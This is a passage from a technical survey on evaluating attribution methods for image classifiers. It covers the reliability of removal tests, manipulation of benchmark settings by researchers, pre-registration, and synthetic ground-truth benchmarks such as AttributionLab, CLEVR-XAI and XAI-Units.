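Including the edge map raised the highest value to 0.48, because the edge map's rank varied less from image to image than the ranks of the real methods did. This is still well below 0.65, which they cite as a common threshold for reliable ratings. They conclude that average scores don't reliably predict how the methods will rank on future images.

That conclusion is right for a single future image but too strong for an average over many. With many images, alpha is practically the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing then estimates how well the average rankings from two separate sets of n images would correlate:

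reliability = n·α / (1 + (n − 1)·α).

For α = 0.13, the result is 0.88 with 50 images and 0.99 with 1,000. For α = 0.04, it is 0.68 with 50 images and 0.98 with 1,000. When α is low, we therefore need more images and should expect many exceptions to the average ranking. A user who needs an explanation of one medical scan can't assume that the best method on average is also the best for that scan.

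Gevaert and colleagues extended the check to 14 attribution methods, 8 image datasets and a wider set of measures, using 256 correctly classified images per dataset. Most measures again had low alphas, and insertion's was among the lowest on almost every dataset. None of the correctness measures they could use on every dataset was consistently the most reliable.

### Consistent measures can be wrong

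High agreement across images doesn't show that a measure is correct, because a test that scored maps only on smoothness would also rank the methods nearly the same way on every image.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, provide an example with a different kind of test. They arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and checked where the relevance in each map fell. "Precision" is the share of the positive relevance that falls on the two photographs of that class. "Sensitivity" is the positive relevance on those two photographs as a share of all the relevance on them, positive and negative. They used 10,000 mosaics for ImageNet and 200 for each of two smaller tests, one with cats and sports cars and one with two similar breeds of mountain dog. The table gives alpha for the four methods with signed scores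 on a ResNet50.

| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Mountain dogs | 0.24 | 0.98 |

On the mountain dogs, the ranking of methods by sensitivity is almost the same for every image, although Fresz and colleagues expected near-random results because the breeds look so alike. This is probably because some methods produce hardly any negative scores. Such a method gets a sensitivity close to 1 wherever it places relevance, so the ranking reflects how the methods use positive and negative scores.

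The values also depend on the classifier. On the ImageNet mosaics, the alpha for precision with all eight methods was 0.71 for the ResNet50 and 0.56 for a VGG11. Fresz and colleagues consider their measures reliable in most cases but recommend using several of them together and judging the combination of dataset, model and method.

This weakens one step in Gevaert and colleagues' procedure. They run many measures on a pilot set of 64 images, discard measures with an alpha below 0.3, and from the rest keep those that correlate little with each other. A low alpha in a pilot is a useful sign that more images may be needed. Filtering on alpha, however, could remove a valid but noisy measure and keep a consistent but biased one.

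### Whether the measures agree with each other

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether different measures capture the same thing. For each method, they correlated its scores for most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first removal across the images. The correlation was 0.77 for DeepSHAP, 0.53 for gradient × input, 0.28 for plain saliency and 0.16 for Deep Taylor.

Both scores measure how much the classifier's confidence fell, but a large fall is good in the first test and bad in the second. The correlation of 0.77 therefore means that DeepSHAP tends to do well in one test on the images where it does badly in the other. A likely cause is that the classifier loses confidence on fragile images whatever is removed, which raises both scores. To reduce this effect, we can subtract the random ordering's score on the same image before computing the correlation.

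The same problem affects the advice to run fewer tests. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores that used a constant colour, blur or random values as the replacement. They conclude that the variants are largely redundant and recommend settling on one replacement rule. But they computed the correlations separately for each method and then averaged them, so the result mainly shows that the same images get high scores under different rules. Two rules can agree on that and still rank the methods differently, as Picard and colleagues found in their experiments. To test whether two measures are redundant for a ranking, we have to compare the rankings they produce.

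When planning an experiment, correlating two methods' scores across images on a single measure shows how much we gain by testing the methods on the same images. Tomsett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.47 to 0.67 between methods when removing the most relevant pixels first and excluding the edge map. They treat a high correlation as a sign that the measure is reliable, but a low one could also mean that the methods fail on different images, which isn't a flaw in the measure.

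### Comparing a map with its own reversal

A deletion area of 0.3 may be excellent for one image and poor for another. Ideally we would compare a map's score with the scores of all possible orderings, but there are far too many. Subtracting the score of one random ordering takes little computation but adds noise.

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, suggest subtracting the score of the reversed map instead. The reversed map contains the same values in the opposite order, so scores of 5, 1 and 3 become 1, 5 and 3. If q is any measure of quality, the quality gap estimate is

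QGE(e) = q(e) − q(reversed e).

A positive value suggests that the map e is better than a typical ordering, and a negative value suggests that it is worse. The calculation requires only one extra evaluation.

They tested the idea on two small tabular datasets with 10 and 9 features, where they could evaluate every ordering (3,628,800 and 362,880). A good correction should preserve the order of the original scores. On the first dataset, the gap ranked 85% of pairs of orderings the same way as the original scores, on average. Subtracting the average score of random orderings took more than six random orderings per map to do as well. The gap's advantage was greatest among the best orderings, which are the ones users care about.

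On ImageNet, Eiras-Franco and colleagues compared the gap with a single random ordering. The gap raised Kendall's rank correlation with the original score by 0.11 to 0.15 across five networks when the units were blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they were single pixels. They also disturbed the images or the networks and checked whether scores and rankings stayed stable after small disturbances and changed after large ones. On this test, scored from 0 to 1, pixel flipping on a ResNet-18 rose from 0.63 to 0.85. Two measures of whether relevance falls inside the object changed by less than 0.03 in either direction.

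These numbers overstate the gap's benefit for ranking methods. A single random ordering can change the ranking only if each map gets a different one. Subtracting the same random result from the score of every map of an image leaves their order unchanged. With ten methods, the gap requires ten extra curves per image, as many as ten shared random orderings would. The gap is most useful for judging a single map with little computation.

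Using the gap also changes what we measure. Their version of pixel flipping keeps the top-ranked features and replaces the rest, so q is an insertion score. Reversing the map keeps the bottom-ranked features, which produces the images of a deletion test. The gap is therefore insertion minus deletion, which Blücher and colleagues call the symmetric relevance gain. For the earlier function max(0.6·x3, x1·x2), it reverses the order that insertion alone gives for four of the 12 pairs of orderings with different insertion means.

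### Picking settings to change the winner

Noise can make a ranking unreliable, and so can the settings chosen by whoever runs the test. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrates this on MNIST by switching between two common replacement rules in a test where lower scores are better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
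| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. A paper could report either column and cite earlier work that used the same rule.

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. The manipulator starts from a set of settings that other researchers would accept and searches it either for the setting that gives a favoured method its best score or for the one that maximises that method's score minus the sum of its competitors' scores. Under the second objective, a setting that lowers the competitors' scores can be as useful as one that raises the favourite's.

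They list four choices that offer this freedom: how many pixels to remove per step, what replaces them, how to summarise the curve and how to normalise the maps. With three acceptable options for each, there would be 81 versions of the test. Even without intending to deceive, someone could arrive at a favourable version by trying a few settings and keeping the one whose results looked most sensible.

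Their remedy, Mean Resilience Rank, ranks the methods across many settings instead of one. The average rank over the two columns above is 1.5 for saliency, 2 for LRP and 2.5 for Kernel SHAP, and switching from one column to the other no longer changes the result. But the manipulator can still choose which settings enter the average. If we added two more rules that ranked the methods as blur does, LRP would lead with 1.5 against 1.75 for saliency. Evaluators therefore have to fix the set of settings in advance too, and they should report the individual rankings next to the average.

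We can also use the manipulator's search as a stress test. For each method, we search the acceptable settings for one where it wins. If only one method ever wins, its lead doesn't depend on which of these settings we choose. If several can win, we should report which method wins under which settings.

### A sheet to fill in before the run

The simplest protection against picking settings after seeing the results is to write them down before computing any. The entries below are invented examples for a comparison of ten methods.

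| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | One ResNet50 with published weights, not adapted |
| Images | 450 test images, spread evenly over the classes, with misclassified ones included |
| Output | Softmax score of the predicted class, for both the maps and the test |
| Units | 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each scored by the average of its pixels |
| Sign rule | Plain gradients by absolute value, all other maps by value |
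| Tuning budget | 20 settings per method, tried on 200 separate images |
| Primary replacement rule | Mean colour |
| Secondary rules | Classical inpainting |
| Measure | Insertion area minus deletion area over all rates, with both curves published |
| Test | Paired t-test at the 5% level with Holm's correction; gaps within ±0.02 count as negligible |
| Controls | Ten random orderings per image and an edge map |

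With the two controls, there are twelve entrants and 66 pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.10, detecting a gap of 0.02 under Bonferroni's correction takes about 443 images, which is why we use 450. We can estimate the standard deviation from the tuning images. The images should come from all classes because scores can depend on the class. In the experiments of Tomsett and colleagues, for instance, frogs got better results than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

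*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, follows several of these rules. It proposes an attribution method for VMamba, an image network that reads a picture as sequences in four directions. Kakati and Puhan chose the method's settings on one set of ImageNet images and tested it on another. Their method explains the difference between an image and a reference made of uniform noise, and they gave Integrated Gradients matching references so that the choice of reference wouldn't decide the comparison. The tests used mean colour and blur, neither of which copied the method's own reference.

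With mean colour as the replacement, Kakati and Puhan's method scored significantly higher than MambaLRP, an LRP variant for this type of network, on both sizes of VMamba. With blur, it was "non-inferior" on the smaller network and "equivalent" on the larger one. Both terms depend on how small a difference counts as negligible. If the margin is ±0.02, for example, a confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.03 for the difference in scores shows that the new method isn't meaningfully worse, and an interval of −0.01 to 0.01 shows that the two are practically equal. Finding no significant difference would show neither, because the test may have used too few images to detect one. They state in the abstract that the advantage depends on the replacement, rather than reporting only the mean-colour result.

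The sheet should also say how to combine the rules. If a method must win under every rule, as we required earlier, we don't need a further correction for the number of rules, because an extra rule can only make the claim harder to support. If a win under any one rule were enough, we would need that correction, because each added rule would be another chance of a false win.

If a choice proves unworkable, for example because the random curve collapses under the primary rule, we can change the entry. We should record the date, the reason and whether anyone had already seen the methods' results. We should also report results from settings we added afterwards in a separate table.

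## Checking the test where the relevant set is known

A ranking can stay the same on new images and still be wrong, because a biased test can have the same bias on those images. We can check whether an ordering test ranks methods correctly by running it on cases where we know which region matters. Zhou and colleagues recommend calibrating new proxy measures this way before relying on them for natural data. The calibration has four steps.

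1. Build a model and inputs for which only a known region can affect the output.
2. Compute each method's maps and score them against that region.
3. Run the ordering test on the same maps.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two rankings.

The second step is hard because the region that can matter is often larger than the smallest relevant set. If a classifier recognises a watermark by any one of its letters, a map that marks a single letter is correct, although it leaves out most of the watermark. Measuring how much of a map's relevance falls inside the known region is fair, but a map that doesn't cover the whole region isn't necessarily wrong.

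### Planting a feature in photographs

Zhou and colleagues' bird photographs, which have random labels and planted artefacts, are one case where the relevant set is known. With 200 test images per pair of species, a classifier that ignores the artefact has a chance below one in 10^43 of scoring 95% or more. A network that scores this high must therefore be using the artefact.

The known region has to include every place where an artefact could have appeared. Suppose one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom. A network might use only the top edge and predict the second class whenever that edge is empty. For a picture with a watermark at the bottom, a correct attribution map would highlight the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all possible regions.

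They measured the share of each map's total absolute relevance inside this union, which should be close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP achieved about half the possible improvement over chance. No method was consistently close to 100%, and the results depended on the type of artefact. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better when the watermark was more visible, although users most need help with artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

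In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the original labels partly informative. If each label stays the same with probability r, from 0.5 to 1, a classifier that ignores the artefact can expect an accuracy of at most r. They treated the artefact and the rest of the picture as two players and computed their Shapley values for accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy p, the artefact's share is at least

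(2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1).

With p = 1 and r = 0.7, for example, the artefact should get at least 80% of the credit. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but most other combinations of method and artefact showed no such trend. This is weaker evidence against the methods than the first experiment, because the formula divides credit for accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a relevance map explains the score of one image, and the two divisions need not match.

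Zhou and colleagues also criticise removal tests because the first removal can leave the output unchanged, as with the earlier x1 OR x2 at (1, 1). This is a fair objection to reading single steps of the curve, but the full curve can still rank the orderings correctly. For example, if we add a third input that the function ignores, the ordering (1, 2, 3) brings the output to 0 after two removals, while (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2) leave it at 1.

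### When the data don't determine the answer

With random labels, a network has only one way to succeed. Many synthetic datasets lack this safeguard, so an accurate network may ignore some of the planted features, though the designers assume it uses them all. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with a large object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it had 100% accuracy on the edge objects and 50% on the central ones, so it had ignored half of the planted features. Two training images are an extreme case, but they show that you can't tell from perfect accuracy which features a network uses.

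The reverse can also happen, with a model relying on a feature that has no relation to the class. Let the class depend on a signal z, and let η be noise that is independent of it. The model sees x1 = z + η and x2 = η, and computes

f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 = z.

On its own, x2 contains no information about the class, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The twelve features without signal in the ROAR validation experiment were also suppressor variables.

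Suppose z has a variance of 1 and η has a variance of 9. The expected squared change in the output is 20 when x1 is replaced with an independent draw and 18 when x2 is. An ordering test therefore treats the two features as almost equally important, which is right for this model. A benchmark that accepts only features related to the class would count the relevance on x2 as a mistake. Wilming and colleagues use this stricter criterion in their work on suppressors, as does *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark that hides small shapes in noisy backgrounds. The criterion suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data. But the known answer used to calibrate a test of relevant sets has to come from the model, so it must include suppressors.

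### Building the network as well

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of each of several colours and predicts the most common one. To recognise a colour, it first has to recognise whole numbers. With ReLU(x) = max(0, x), the function

I_>i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

gives 1 for whole numbers above i and 0 for all others. Subtracting I_>5 from I_>4 leaves a detector that responds only to 5. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a further unit responds only if all three match. Convolutional layers then add up the matches for each colour, and these sums become the logits. The complete network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

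Every coloured pixel affects its colour's logit equally and the background affects no logit, which makes it possible to check a method's settings as well as its general approach. Integrated Gradients did not meet Zhang and colleagues' threshold with a black reference, but did with the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

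In this network, changing a pixel's red value by one step out of 255 removes the pixel's whole contribution, whereas the same change would rarely have a noticeable effect on a trained classifier. Methods that add noise to the image may therefore do worse on this network than on ordinary ones.

Rao and colleagues' DiFull is closer to practice because it keeps a trained classifier and changes only the connections. It arranges several photographs in a grid and processes each one separately, so the score for a class depends on a single cell. Any relevance assigned to another cell must be wrong. The gradient in those other cells is exactly zero, so plain saliency passes automatically.

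Grad-CAM can fail the DiFull test. Suppose one feature map is equally active in all four cells of a grid, and the score depends only on the first cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid and weights the map by that average in every cell, so it puts three quarters of its relevance in cells that can't affect the score. DiFull detects this mistake but gives little information about how well a method assigns relevance among the pixels within the correct cell.

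*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses much smaller networks, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour, as unit tests do in software. In one network, an input value of zero is meaningful, like a heart rate of zero. Gradient × input always gives a feature with that value a score of zero, whatever the feature's effect, and the method's mean squared error was 11.9. Integrated Gradients had no error.

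However, a known formula alone doesn't determine how to divide credit between features that act together. Lee and colleagues derive their correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, so these scores also depend on a replacement rule. For images, the benchmark uses trained networks, and the correct answer is less certain. When shapes and backgrounds were paired evenly, three methods assigned 94% to 96% of their relevance to the shape for a convolutional network but only 68% to 71% for a transformer. The methods may have done worse on the transformer, or the transformer may have used more of the background.

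### Questions about synthetic scenes

Another way to control what matters is to ask the model a question. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because the program that generates the scene sets the sphere's position, it can outline the sphere's pixels exactly. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions.

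Arras and colleagues use two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance on the target object. Rank accuracy is the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the object, counting as many pixels as the object contains. The table gives averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column gives mass accuracy for all the objects.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, target | Mass accuracy, all objects |
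|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings on the same questions they used to test it, so the values are somewhat optimistic. Integrated Gradients, for instance, reached only 0.27 on both target measures with a black reference instead of the average colour. Grad-CAM's low values are partly due to its coarse maps, and its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 for target objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

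Because the network is trained, it isn't guaranteed to use only the target object. It could also use the object's shadow, which the outline leaves out, or compare the object with its neighbours. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only questions about colour, where the answer has to come from the object itself. The results barely changed, with mass accuracy of 0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for Integrated Gradients. The outlines are therefore a reasonable approximation of the relevant set, though the network may still need other objects to identify the one the question refers to.

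These results conflict with two earlier tests. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random in ROAR, and Guided Backprop failed a version of the weight-randomisation check that Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that altering the models and images made those tests unreliable. That may be true, but the earlier tests also used different networks and images. Running ROAR on the question-answering network would show whether the test or the setting caused the conflict.

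*FunnyBirds* (2023), a benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, uses a program to draw imaginary birds and can leave out the beak, eyes, wings, feet or tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such images are familiar inputs for the classifier. This makes it possible to measure a part's effect by removing it instead of covering it with an artificial patch. Five parts give only 32 combinations, few enough to test them all.

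### Comparing the ordering test with the known answer

Most of these benchmarks score attribution methods directly and leave out the last two steps of the calibration. Zhang and colleagues carried out those steps on their colour-counting network for three tests: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of pixels. They also built a second version of the network to imitate a trained classifier's reaction to unfamiliar images. Its extra channels respond to any colour outside the planned set and feed into the counting layers through random connections. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking of the methods and the ranking by the known answer.

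| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

All three tests agreed less with the known answer when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours. This supports the concern about off-distribution images, because the two networks behave identically on intact pictures. But Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly the network reacts, so 0.02 isn't an estimate of how badly insertion performs on trained classifiers. Correlations between short rankings are also imprecise. With ten methods, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level.

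Unfamiliar colours have no effect on the simpler network, so they can't explain insertion's correlation of 0.42 there. The known answer counts every pixel of the winning colour as relevant, but the smallest relevant set is much smaller. If an image has 300 red and 200 blue pixels, restoring ten red pixels on the plain background gives logits of 10 and 0, and the softmax score for red is already 0.99995. A map that marks only those ten pixels does as well on insertion as one that marks all 300, but it gets a much lower score against the known answer. Several insertion curves did coincide on this network. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing two different targets. To calibrate insertion properly, we would have to score the maps against the smallest relevant sets, which are easy to work out for a network that only counts pixels.

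Evidence from time series points to similar problems. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted a pattern at a random position in series of 150 noisy measurements. The two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or its length. Four patterns and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets. They trained two networks on each dataset and computed maps with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They scored the maps against the planted position, and also with a removal test that subtracts the most-relevant-first curve from the least-relevant-first curve.

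When maps were scored against the known answer, the class with the stronger or longer pattern got better scores in seven of the eight datasets, but the removal test favoured the other class in six. Baer and colleagues also correlated the two scores within each series, and the averages by dataset and class ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. They conclude that removal tests may not show whether a map has found the features that distinguish the classes.

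These averages hide a large difference between the two networks. The next table uses Baer and colleagues' detailed results for the dataset with short and long waves, averaged over the three methods, with noise as the replacement.

| Network and class | Known answer | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, short wave | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| ResNet, long wave | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| InceptionTime, short wave | 0.35 | 0.20 |
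| InceptionTime, long wave | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The two measures contradict each other on the ResNet but agree on InceptionTime. This is probably because the ResNet defaults to "long wave" when a series is damaged. If so, it would keep predicting "long wave" for series in that class whichever points we removed, and no map could do well on them. This is a serious problem for comparing classes, but it matters less for comparing methods because every method is tested on the same classes. The low correlations within single series are more worrying for a ranking of methods, although there are only three methods to rank.

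The known relevant set is also questionable here, because a network can recognise a short wave partly by the plain noise that follows it, where a long wave would have continued. Baer and colleagues mark only the wave itself as relevant, so a map that also highlights this noise scores lower. Using the union of all possible regions, as Zhou and colleagues do, would avoid this problem. Baer and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a network may need only the edges of a pattern.

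### Trying every subset of a coarse grid

All these cases require a special model or special inputs. For an ordinary classifier and an ordinary photograph, we can still find the optimal relevant set by dividing the picture into few enough pieces. The hardness theorems describe how the work grows with the number of components, so they don't prevent a full search of a small grid.

A grid of 4 by 4 patches has 2^16 = 65,536 subsets. With 64 random replacements for each, the search takes about 4.2 million classifier runs per image. At the 10,000 runs per second assumed earlier, this takes about seven minutes per image, or about six hours for 50 images. We then pick the subset with the lowest distortion for each number of patches from 0 to 16.

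Picking the lowest estimate makes the result look too good, as it does with the lower envelope of several methods' curves. There are 12,870 ways to keep eight of the 16 patches. If all these subsets were equally good and each estimate had an independent error of 0.01, the lowest estimate would be about 0.04 below the true value. We can correct this by measuring the best hundred subsets of each size again.

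The stored results also give us the best possible ordering of the 16 patches. Let B(S) be the lowest total distortion with which we can build up the set S one patch at a time. Then B(∅) = D(∅), and for every other set

B(S) = D(S) + the smallest B(S without i) over all patches i in S.

We work from small sets to large ones and record which patch gave the smallest value at each step. Tracing these choices back from the full image gives the ordering with the lowest average distortion. This takes 524,288 simple steps and no further classifier runs. If we also store the average score of each subset, we can compute every method's insertion and deletion areas from the same results.

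If we know both the best sets and the best ordering, we can separate two reasons why a map falls short. For the earlier function max(0.6·x3, x1·x2), the best single variable has a distortion of 0.08 and the best pair has 0, so the best sets average 0.04. No single ordering achieves both, and the best one, A, averages 0.08. Ordering B averages 0.25, which is 0.21 more than the best sets. Of that excess, 0.04 is unavoidable when one ordering is used for all rates, and the other 0.17 is how much worse B is than A.

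Running the search on a trained classifier would answer questions that ordering tests leave open at this resolution. We could measure how far each method is from the optimum, not just from the other methods. We could also check whether the best sets are nested, and whether a test that needs less compute, such as deletion or ROAD, ranks the methods by their true distance from the optimum.

The answers apply only to 16 large patches. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch has 3,136 pixels. If four patches preserve the score, the smallest relevant set of pixels has at most 12,544 members, but it could have only a few hundred. A method that ranks large patches well may still be poor at choosing pixels within them. A finer grid quickly becomes impractical, since at the same speed a 5 by 5 grid takes about two and a half days per image and a 7 by 7 grid takes more than 100,000 years. The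 search also can't determine which replacement rule to use.

### Whether the results carry over to natural images

The main objection to built cases is that a method that succeeds on them may still fail on ordinary classifiers and photographs. Lee and colleagues accept this limitation, and their results illustrate it. In a unit test where features cancel each other, a version of LIME had an error of 0.092 on the hand-built network and Integrated Gradients had 0.175. On networks trained for the same task, the errors were 0.113 and 0.060, so the order reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network cancels features by switching off single units, which blocks the gradient, while a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units. The trained networks also reproduced the task imperfectly, so the known answer is less exact for them.

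The check is mainly useful for finding failures, which is how Zhang and colleagues use their network. If a method is said to work for a whole class of models, one failure within that class refutes the claim, while a pass proves little. Likewise, if an ordering test ranks methods wrongly when the relevant set is known, we need a specific reason to trust its rankings when the set is unknown.

A failure is stronger evidence against the test if the built case resembles the planned comparison. We can keep the same architecture, kind of photographs, replacement rule and patches, and only change the labels and add an artefact. The full search on a coarse grid is even closer to the planned comparison because it uses the original classifier and images.

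Software faults also carry over to natural images. Lee and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on a network where some features provably have no effect on the predicted probabilities. The version in Captum, a widely used software library, assigned relevance to those features, with an average error of 62.9. The library was applying a normalisation step to the softmax outputs instead of the logits. When Lee and colleagues applied it to the logits, as DeepLIFT's original design specifies, the error fell to zero. On a natural photograph, the faulty map would have looked like just another disagreement between methods.
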